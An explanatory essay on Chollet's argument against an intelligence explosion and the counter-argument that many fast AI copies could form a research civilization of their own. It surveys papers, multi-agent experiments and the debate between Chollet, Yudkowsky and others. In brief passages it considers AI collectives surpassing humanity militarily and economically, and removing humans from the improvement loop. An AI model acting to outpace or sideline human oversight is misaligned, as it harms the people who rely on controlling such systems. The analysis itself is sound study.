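# The AI-civilization reply to Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

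## What did Chollet argue about intelligence and civilization?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far past the human level, driven by AI that designs better AI. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

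The loop in this argument, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, is now called recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, links the term's current popularity to AI systems that write code without human supervision. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. But such a loop can exist without an intelligence explosion, since it might run slowly or each round might yield less than the one before.

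François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras, has made the best-known case that recursive self-improvement is real but won't cause an intelligence explosion. He published it as an essay on 27 November 2017, while working at Google, and has since co-founded the AI company Ndea. His first critics knew the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but his website now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", the title also used on the Lifeboat Foundation's copy. Chollet argues that intelligence resides mostly in civilization and only a little in individual brains, so AI will improve gradually, at civilization's pace. One reply is that he is right about civilization but that gradual improvement doesn't follow, because many copies of an AI could form a civilization of their own.

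### The argument in six premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", wrote the fullest reply to Chollet's essay. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. Chollet's words in the list below come from those quotations, except for two passages that Yudkowsky does not quote, which come from Crivello's blog reply, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

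1. Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Chollet rejected the picture of a "brain in jar" that engineers could make smarter without limit. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would last more than a few days, and he pointed to feral children, who cannot acquire language once they return to human company. Tuning the brain alone, he thought, does as little for intelligence as a faster conveyor belt does for a factory's output.

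2. Most human intelligence is externalized: the ability to solve problems lies in books, tools, institutions and other people, outside any one brain. Brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". In one of the passages from Crivello, Chollet suggested that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a discovery than a single transistor matters to a chip.

3. No single human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and only civilization might. This is the other passage from Crivello. Chollet called it "a purely empirical statement": billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has done it. If superhuman AI arrives, civilization as a whole will have created it.

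4. No single AI will design a greater one either. Chollet asked whether the superhuman AIs of the future would be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and answered "No, no more than any of us can."

5. AIs will join a loop that civilization already runs. People build tools, and the tools help people build better tools, AI included. Better brains would be one more contribution to this process and would not change its character.

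6. The loop advances at a roughly linear pace. Whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, the step that holds back the whole however fast the rest may go. Chollet denied that any complex real-world system follows the equation X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a greater than 1, in which each round multiplies ability by the same factor and growth is exponential. His main evidence was science: physics, he judged, progressed about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

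Chollet concluded that intelligence is already growing at the level of civilization, and that it will continue to grow in the age of AI without exploding.

The number of brains supports the third premise less than it seems to. Crivello compared the premise to declaring, before anyone had done it, that no human can run 100 metres in under ten seconds. Nearly all of those billions of people lived before there were computers, and very few of the rest ever tried to build an AI, so they hardly count as billions of failed attempts.

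Yudkowsky disputed the fourth. He argued that to get from humans to AIs, Chollet needs a general rule that however far human civilization gets on a problem after much effort, no single agent can get significantly further on its own. His counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and, in three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything human players had worked out. This refutes the general rule but doesn't settle the case of AI research, because Go has exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, and research mostly has neither. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between the two kinds of problem and asked why AI design should be the exception. The only reason given in Chollet's essay is that no human has managed it.

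The fourth premise, that no single AI will design a greater AI, does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, and the later dispute is about this gap. In the third premise, Chollet denies that individuals can design a greater intelligence but allows that civilization may be able to. His conclusion therefore also requires the fifth and sixth premises, that AIs will join human civilization rather than form their own, and that its pace will stay much the same once they have joined. He offered evidence, which his critics dispute, that the pace is linear. But he mostly treated the claim that AIs will merely contribute to our civilization as following from what he had already said. Yudkowsky noticed this too, and read the passage as reasoning onward from the claim that AI cannot produce much better AI, without adding new support for it. A reader could accept the first four premises and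 still ask why the civilization that builds the next AI has to be made of humans.

### No free lunch, and the lives of geniuses

Chollet backed the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem from computer science, which states that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He inferred that all intelligence is specialized for some kind of problem and that general intelligence does not exist. In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

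Yudkowsky showed what goes wrong using a coin of unknown bias and several ways of predicting the next flip. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Nothing beats it on a coin with exactly that bias, but it does badly on most other coins. Another predictor follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does about as well on the 73% coin as the predictor built for it, and it can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the flips keep repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule drifts towards 1/3 for heads and stays there, while a person sees the pattern and soon predicts every flip with near-certainty.

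So Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed guess, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule, at least for the kinds of sequences the real world produces. The theorem is still true, but it averages over every possible sequence. If all sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip, and no predictor would have an edge. In the real world, they are not equally likely. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* argued that the superintelligent machines worth thinking about are those that would outperform humans in this universe, and that it doesn't matter if they would be helpless in a purely random one. Chollet's claims about culture and externalized intelligence never depended on the theorem, so he loses little by giving it up.

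Chollet's other side argument concerns people with extremely high IQs. He wrote that if the brain were the defining factor in problem-solving, such people would solve problems thought unsolvable and "would take over the world", but that in practice they do not. Aaronson replied with just the names of von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, each with a question mark. Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, gave Chollet more credit. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), he agreed that individuals who profoundly influenced history typically did not do so through intelligence alone, and cited the "rather sad story" of William James Sidis.

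Yudkowsky's answer works even if Chollet is right about the geniuses. He argued that humans differ very little from one another because they reproduce sexually. If a mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten (0.5 to the tenth power is 1/1,024). That is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes by much. Complex mental machinery must therefore be close to universal in the species, and Einstein cannot have had much that other people lack. His brain was also not 100 times larger than normal, or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky described all of humanity as "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. The careers of geniuses are evidence only about small variations within that dot. Using them to judge what other minds could do is like studying the cleverest chimpanzees,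 finding no rockets, and concluding that no human will walk on the Moon. This argument answers Chollet's evidence but leaves open how much more a far larger or faster mind would achieve.

Chollet later kept the argument but refined it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *François Chollet*, he distinguished potential intelligence, which IQ measures, from the intelligence a person gets to express. He said Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk. Crivello uses the same example to argue the opposite, since plenty of physicists had tenure, colleagues and laboratories, but Einstein discovered special relativity while working in the patent office. In June 2024, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet*, that differences in human intelligence are mostly genetic and that no amount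 of training data would turn a person of low intelligence into Einstein. He concluded that AI needs a better architecture, not just more data. This is compatible with his 2017 essay if architecture sets the potential and circumstances determine how much of it is expressed, but it gives the brain a larger role than the essay did.

### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's clearest later statement on self-improvement came in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He said something like an explosion is probably possible, to some extent, within one specific field of tasks, but denied that it carries over to a whole system. He compared such a system to a device that measures its own acceleration and responds with more thrust. The device will not reach infinite speed, because air resistance grows until it caps the speed,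 and without air some other limit would apply. He said science behaves the same way. It improves itself, since discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, yet it consumes exponentially more resources for a linear output. The first people in a new field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, need more expensive experiments, and spend more effort keeping up with one another. He expected a self-improving AI to meet the same friction.

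Chollet also said that none of this amounted to a mathematical proof and that he was "not trying to prove anything", only to question a dominant narrative. This concedes Aaronson's earlier complaint that nothing in the essay came close to establishing the impossibility claimed in its title. He is left with a serious argument from analogy with science. Others have reached similar conclusions. In 2026, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argued that an explosive loop requires models to keep improving models, each generation to bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. It predicts that friction will keep these conditions from being met, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

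Since then Chollet has talked less about an intelligence explosion and more about how to build general AI. He told Patel that larger language models gain skill without gaining intelligence, by which he means the ability to master unfamiliar problems from very little data. In a workshop talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports the same view from another talk. These claims are about how to build a general intelligence and have little bearing on what would happen once somebody had built one.

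Chollet's current company, Ndea, is the subject of a 2026 Y Combinator interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to a machine-written summary on Summify, Ndea prioritizes recursive self-improvement and efficiency over scale, and aims to remove humans from the continuous loop of improvement. If the summary is accurate, this aim fits poorly with Chollet's fifth premise, in which AIs contribute to a process that human civilization runs. He has not contradicted himself, though, because a loop without humans could still run into friction.

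Crivello had argued plainly that once a first such AI exists, people could run a million copies of it, but no direct answer from Chollet has come to light. He did tell the Lex Fridman Podcast that more researchers mean more communication overhead, and in May 2024 he said that using language models to generate a hundred times more papers "will not accelerate science, it will slow it down" (quoted in Willison 2024). He might well say that a million AI researchers would have the same problem as a growing number of human ones. But the 2024 remark was about verbose papers with little in them, and the overhead he described in 2019 falls on people who must each learn a field from the beginning and then explain themselves to colleagues. He has not said whether copies of a single AI would have the same overhead.

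## How could AI copies form a civilization of their own?

Chollet denied that future AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, comparing them with "any of us". The comparison is fair if he meant each AI on its own. But if he meant all of them together, it undermines his argument, because he allows that humanity as a whole may create AI greater than itself.

Even if civilization does the inventing, and a lone AI of human ability would get no further than a lone human, an AI is a program, and its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for. With better hardware, they can also make each copy think faster than a person. If the copies divide the work, share results and build on what earlier copies found, they are doing what Chollet thinks human civilization does, so the fair comparison is between the whole population of copies and humanity. If a civilization can create an intelligence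 greater than its members', perhaps the copies can too, and their owners can then copy the improved AI and set those copies to work on the next. An intelligence explosion may therefore happen even if no single AI can cause one.

In *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an early response to Chollet, a blogger who liked his view of civilization pointed out that it "rules out only a singular super-intelligent agent" appearing out of nowhere. The remark is about the argument's logic, not how likely an explosion is. An explosion would still require AI copies to work together and make progress faster than people do.

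Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) gives a commercial reason to run a population of AI copies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Ngo argues that even a developer who trains only one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times to get more useful work out of it. Where the work involves finding new knowledge, the developer also benefits from putting the copies in contact so that they can share what they find.

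The copies would also start with existing human knowledge. Much of Chollet's externalized intelligence is text and software, and AI developers already train their systems on it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes large language models as the "cultural ratchet made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's image for knowledge that builds up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. An AI civilization would begin with most of humanity's libraries, mathematics and code, but without laboratories, factories or the know-how that nobody has written down.

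### Helping human civilization or outrunning it

In the weak version of the reply, AI copies join human science and speed it up. Chollet's fifth premise, that AIs will contribute to a loop that civilization already runs, would then be true, and only his sixth, that the loop will keep its roughly linear pace, would be false. In the strong version, the copies form a separate civilization that outpaces the human one, which would make both premises false.

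Boaz Barak stated the weak version in one sentence of a post on 9 December 2017. He wrote that humans have made significant progress in 200,000 years, so simulating a larger population of even average humans at greater speed would speed up scientific discovery. But he didn't expect progress to come that way. Unlike Chollet, he thought science was already accelerating, and he expected it to go on accelerating because people keep using their tools and understanding to build better tools. He also doubted that it helps to think of computer systems as a new species, so his post gives little support to the strong version.

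Evans and colleagues, all three affiliated with Google, share more of Chollet's outlook than Barak does but still expect an intelligence explosion. They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit rather than a better brain. Their examples are larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion humans working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and they think the old picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

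This is close to the weak version, since humans remain involved. Still, a trillion agents would mean 125 for every living person, and at that ratio it is hard to say whose civilization it is. The number of agents probably matters less than how often they have to wait for people. To a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a human, a week's wait for a signature would feel like almost a year. If AI research needed many such signatures, the mixed civilization would progress at a human pace however many agents it had. The strong version would be true in practice if few were needed, even with humans formally in charge.

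The plainest statement of the strong version is in *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a LessWrong post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity. The post disputes the central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The author imagines emulating the brains of some clever friends who work well in large teams, which means making working software copies of them, and then running billions of these copies at 100 times human speed. This collective could plausibly "accomplish centuries of scientific and technological progress within years" and would probably soon surpass humanity economically, scientifically and militarily. AIs as smart and cooperative as the friends could do the same. The author counts the collective as a superintelligence by the book's definition, although no member is cleverer than the original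 friends.

At 100 times human speed, the copies would do a century of thinking every year, so the claim depends on whether a century of thought brings a century of progress. It also depends on the copies' talent for teamwork, which the author assumes from the start. The author does not forecast this future, and concedes that billions of human-level copies are likely not the most efficient route to superintelligence and that developers would probably go on to build faster, smarter and more unified minds.

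### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains quality superintelligence with Bostrom's analogy to the difference between humans and other animals.

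Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage at length. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is eight million hours, or a little over 900 years without a break. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. Even at 10,000 times, Bostrom wrote, a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet.

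The reply based on AI copies combines speed with numbers. Its strong version amounts to the claim that enough fast copies would be a collective superintelligence, meaning that they would outperform "existing cognitive systems," including human civilization. No copy has to be cleverer than a good human researcher. Much of Chollet's evidence therefore doesn't count against the reply. The octopus, the feral children and the high-IQ people who do not take over the world all concern how much a single mind can do, and the reply could be right even if he is right about that.

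Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more minds. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. A collective does best on tasks that split into parts, and its members must spend effort communicating. They can bring different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

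Bostrom also distinguished what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. He judged that all three forms could achieve the same things indirectly, because each could eventually create the other two. The reply can therefore conclude that a civilization of fast but otherwise ordinary minds would go on to design a quality superintelligence, without assuming one at the start.

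### What digital minds can share

In *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. Four would help even an AI that worked alone: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, and the freedom to move to a better computer. The other two matter most for a civilization.

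One advantage AIs have over humans is lossless replication. A human expert takes decades to train, and the expert's successor begins again as a baby. Developers can copy both an AI's program and its memory, so the ten-thousandth copy begins with everything the first had learned. They could also run one AI through many lifetimes of simulated experience in a specialty, start thousands of copies of that specialist when needed, and stop them afterwards without losing anything.

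AIs can also share experience, since one can replay what another saw and did. Copies with the same design can even pool the raw learning signal, the small numerical adjustments by which a neural network learns, so that each learns from what happened to all of them. People, by contrast, have to compress what they know into speech or writing, which other people have to unpack, and information is lost at both ends. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of somebody else's decisions can lack causal information that a learner needs to decide well itself. Even so, they find it plausible that the cultural evolution of superintelligent AIs would eventually be much faster than human cultural evolution.

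They also divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, modelled on the processes that made humans more capable:

- Genetic improvement changes the design of the AI itself, meaning its code, its architecture and the chips it runs on.
- Memetic improvement works through products that save later effort, such as papers, proofs, software tools and simulators. Other AIs can use these directly, and developers can train the next generation on them.
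- Cooperative improvement works through specialization. A division of labour frees resources, and the collective spends them on more members and finer specialties. Einstein could have owned every physics text of the time, the report points out, and still not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

Memetic and cooperative improvement make up the loop that Chollet attributes to civilization. They produced most of the improvement in recent human history because genes change so slowly. AIs could run the same loop and also alter their own designs quickly, which humans have never been able to do. Chollet bases his expectation that better brains would make no qualitative difference on the history of a civilization whose brains hardly changed.

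There is better evidence for memetic improvement than for cooperative improvement. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess and shogi, reached superhuman play by learning from games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed. In today's groups of AI agents, by contrast, specialization often means little more than giving the same model different instructions, and the gains often come from running agents in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether cooperative improvement will ever play a major part.

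### Ten thousand copies at fifty times human speed

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a competent human researcher, each at 50 times human speed. If the copies kept human working hours, they would do 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 researcher-years of thinking every calendar year. In two years, they would do as much thinking as 10,000 human researchers do in a century. If they never stopped, the total would be more than four times as large, assuming a human researcher works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

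There could be far more than ten thousand copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would be enough to run ten billion instances for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They warn that the trend may not last and that more advanced AIs may each need far more computing power. But if developers could run millions or billions of human-level AIs, each orders of magnitude faster than now, they think it would be hard to deny that this was the step to superintelligence.

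The company could also get its 500,000 researcher-years from 500,000 copies running at human speed, but speed matters when each discovery depends on the one before. A century-long chain of such discoveries would still take the human-speed copies up to a century, however many there were.

Some of the reading group's members doubted that having more scientists helps science at all. One had counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists probably grew. This member blamed poor organization, saying that the scientific community cannot take in most of what it produces. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought that earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries, and said that each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last. Extra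 copies may add little if the trouble is organization, unless they organize themselves better than scientists do. If easy discoveries are running out, fast copies would use them up sooner and then meet the same hard problems as everyone else.

Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need no more than about a tenth of the time. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 researcher-years. The company's copies put in as many in one year, so they meet this standard if only thinking time is counted.

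Besides thinking time, though, the experts get ten years of experiments, while the copies get one. The standard applies to virtually every field of human activity, while the case supposes only competent researchers. The standard also assumes that the experts coordinate well, which the copies may not do.

### Who argued for copies in 2017, and who did not

Yudkowsky mostly defended a different argument from the AI-civilization reply. In his MIRI post of 6 December 2017, he asked why one AGI with a larger brain, greater speed and better software, perhaps specialized in programming as no human brain is, would not get more done than all of human civilization. In Bostrom's terms, this argument relies on quality as well as speed. Yudkowsky thought it mattered little whether one imagines "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as the system behaves from outside as if it coherently pursued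 goals. He also cited a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of coordinated opponents, which is a difficulty for arguments that rely on the number of copies.

He did supply two parts of the reply. He argued that human knowledge grows slowly partly because every new person has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". He also expected that greatly speeding up AI researchers' brains would make AI research go a good deal faster.

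Crivello came closer to the full argument with his million copies. So did a commenter in the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, who pointed to *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. According to the commenter, Hanson's "ems", which are emulated human minds, could take off just by producing more of the hardware they run on, even if none ever became smarter than the smartest humans. This growth would enlarge a civilization without improving any of its minds, so it wouldn't yet be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but the larger population might start one.

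Yudkowsky and Ngo both compared humans with chimpanzees but drew very different lessons. Yudkowsky argued that the gap between the two species shows what a better brain can do. Ngo, closer to Chollet's view, argued that no single human was ever clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, and that millions of humans did so through cultural evolution.

Yudkowsky's case for the single agent depends on refuting the claim that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has. His counterexamples include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo Zero, which later surpassed human play at Go without the large collection of human games that the original AlphaGo started from. He added that human civilization also taught itself by a sort of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

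The objection that research, unlike Go, mostly lacks clear results is weaker now than in 2017, because AI systems have since gone past human civilization in parts of research too. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the systems that produced these results had learned from human work, but they still got further than civilization had, which is what the rule was about.

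As in Go, the results in these successes are easy to check. A proof is valid or it isn't, and anyone can count the steps in an algorithm. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Judging whether a new system is more intelligent in general is much harder, and Genewein and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. Without a test that works above the human level and keeps up with the pace of change, they write, self-improvement might stall or go wrong. The lack of a quick and reliable test is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's question of why AI design should be an exception. A defender of the reply from copies can leave that dispute open because they have already granted Chollet's rule about single agents.

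## Would many copies work together as a civilization?

For the reply to hold, the many AI copies would have to keep what they find, pass it on and build on it. Human groups vary widely in how well they do this. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills and ideas change as people pass them on, have tried to explain why.

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich treat a human society as a "collective brain". In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they argue that its rate of innovation depends on how large and well connected it is, how faithfully people transmit what they know, and how much they differ. Much of this is close to Chollet's own view. Muthukrishna advises innovators that "it's better to be social rather than smart" in LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016).

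There could easily be many AI copies, but a large population may help them less than it helps people. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* summarizes Henrich's mathematical model of population size. Everybody in the model learns equally well, but skill varies more in a large population, which lets the population move past its average learner and keep innovating. Small populations lack this variation and tend to lose difficult skills. Software can be copied perfectly, so AI copies wouldn't need a large population to preserve their skills. Extra copies would bring new ideas only if they differed from one another.

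Even among people, the gains from a larger population taper off. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population size, and music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations. If the complexity of the copies' culture were proportional to the logarithm of their number, going from ten thousand copies to ten billion would make it only two and a half times as complex.

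Too much connection can also reduce how much knowledge a population accumulates. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study of the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people who use 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew all of them. The article also reports experiments and models in which partly connected populations accumulated more knowledge than populations where everyone could learn from everyone. Separate groups find different solutions, which they can later combine. Copies that shared every memory at once would be fully connected. Their owners could avoid the problem by keeping teams apart for a while, which is easier with software than with human scientists.

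Diversity also has a drawback. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek et al., 2022) models people who can study M fields, each with a brain of limited capacity b. Someone who studies one field reaches skill b in it, while someone who studies them all reaches only b/M in each. Specialists know more about their fields but have less in common, so they find it harder to coordinate. An AI model that has read much of what people have written is far less limited by b. Its copies could specialize and still share a broad education, though that shared education might leave them too much alike.

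### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky, in his MIRI reply to Chollet, took this as evidence that one brain can beat a thousand working in parallel if it is a little more talented and practised than they are. He presumed that the crowd lost because human speech is slow and carries little information.

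Thousands of extra minds apparently added little against Kasparov, but if the problem was slow speech, minds that communicate better might do better. Chess is also hard to divide up, because the whole crowd has to agree on one move at a time. And Kasparov was stronger than the people he faced, whereas copies of a good AI researcher would all be equally good. A fairer test, which nobody has run, would be a game between a thousand players as strong as Kasparov and Kasparov alone.

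Copies would probably communicate better than people. *Superintelligence 5* lists shared goals and, for some kinds of AI, shared memories among the advantages of digital minds. Genewein and colleagues add that human organizations need many layers of management because people can exchange so little information. An AI chief executive might communicate with every employee directly and do without most of those layers.

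Chollet wrote that "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them", so communication would limit the gains from improving the parts. Yudkowsky asked why this wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He took the growth of human brains over the last few million years as evidence that the returns to a larger brain had been increasing. That is a fair answer about the parts of one brain, but separate minds that send each other messages may be harder to coordinate.

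Speed alone won't remove those coordination problems. Suppose a chief executive receives one message from each of 10,000 copies, and each message would take a person a minute to read. At 50 times human speed, the executive reads them all in about three hours and twenty minutes. In that time, each worker, also running at 50 times human speed, has done almost a week of round-the-clock work. To keep up, the executive needs a channel that carries more information than text, or several copies of itself that can merge what they learn. Most AI agents today, which are models that act in steps and use tools, have neither. When they work in teams, they mostly exchange written messages and files, much as people do.

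### How alike would the copies be?

Human organizations benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent a group of identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, could get the second benefit.

Measurements of current models give some reason for doubt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

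A correlation that high makes a crowd nearly useless for averaging out mistakes. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors that all correlate at r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. This number never exceeds 1/r, however large n is. At a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited crowd is equivalent to five independent forecasters, and at 0.77 it is equivalent to 1.3. These models came from three different companies, and copies of a single model would probably be even more alike.

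Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the ones that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A population that can check answers needs only one member to find the right one, so similarity should hurt much less in proofs and programs, where answers can be checked, than in questions of judgement.

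Some of the sameness is also easy to reduce. Giving each copy a different random number can stop them from all making the same choice, though it doesn't give them any new knowledge. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could finish eight jobs only if at least six agents sent a request to A and at least two sent one to B. When every agent in a group received a different random number, the total number of requests to A hardly changed, but the choices within groups became mixed enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job.

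Evans and colleagues offer more hopeful evidence. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate among several perspectives while they think, a "society of thought", and that amplifying this debate improves accuracy on hard problems. If one model can argue usefully with itself, two copies of it presumably can too. Copies would also come to know different things as they specialized and gathered different memories, but it is much less clear how far their errors would differ.

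### Experiments on groups of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of capability, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who could talk to one another, some had both, and the "independent" teams had neither.

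The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. The agents could study different aspects of a company at once and then combine their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Crafting an object there takes a few steps in a fixed order. One coordinated team assigned one agent a quick recipe lookup and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

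Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is only limited evidence against a civilization of highly capable copies, because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget to test whether a fixed amount of thinking should be divided among several agents. A company that starts another thousand copies adds thinking, and may still get more done even if a good part of that thinking goes to coordination. The experiment bears more directly on whether the company should buy many copies or let a few think for longer. Its models are also at least a year old.

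Coordination does seem to take more work as the team grows. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text each agent had to process was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones. But this measures efficiency, and an inefficient large team can still do what a small one cannot. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the cases in which AI went past human mathematics, came from many agents working together, according to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026).

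*Worse Together* is about cooperation between agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, between four and 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs, and the agents share a computing budget too small for all of them. An AI civilization doing research would face the same problem whenever its experiments competed for chips. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. Participation fell sharply as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four ever did anything, but only 10% did in teams of 16.

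Direct messages didn't always help. In a setting where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them, perhaps because the agents could already share notes on patients.

Better organization closed much of the gap. Teams of four and eight that shared a computing budget beat the single agent once they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value, but teams of 16 did not. At the clinic, clearer rules about when to book raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The gap that Paliskara and colleagues measured therefore reflected bad organization as much as any limit on what groups can do. Copies with one shared goal would also avoid some of these conflicts.

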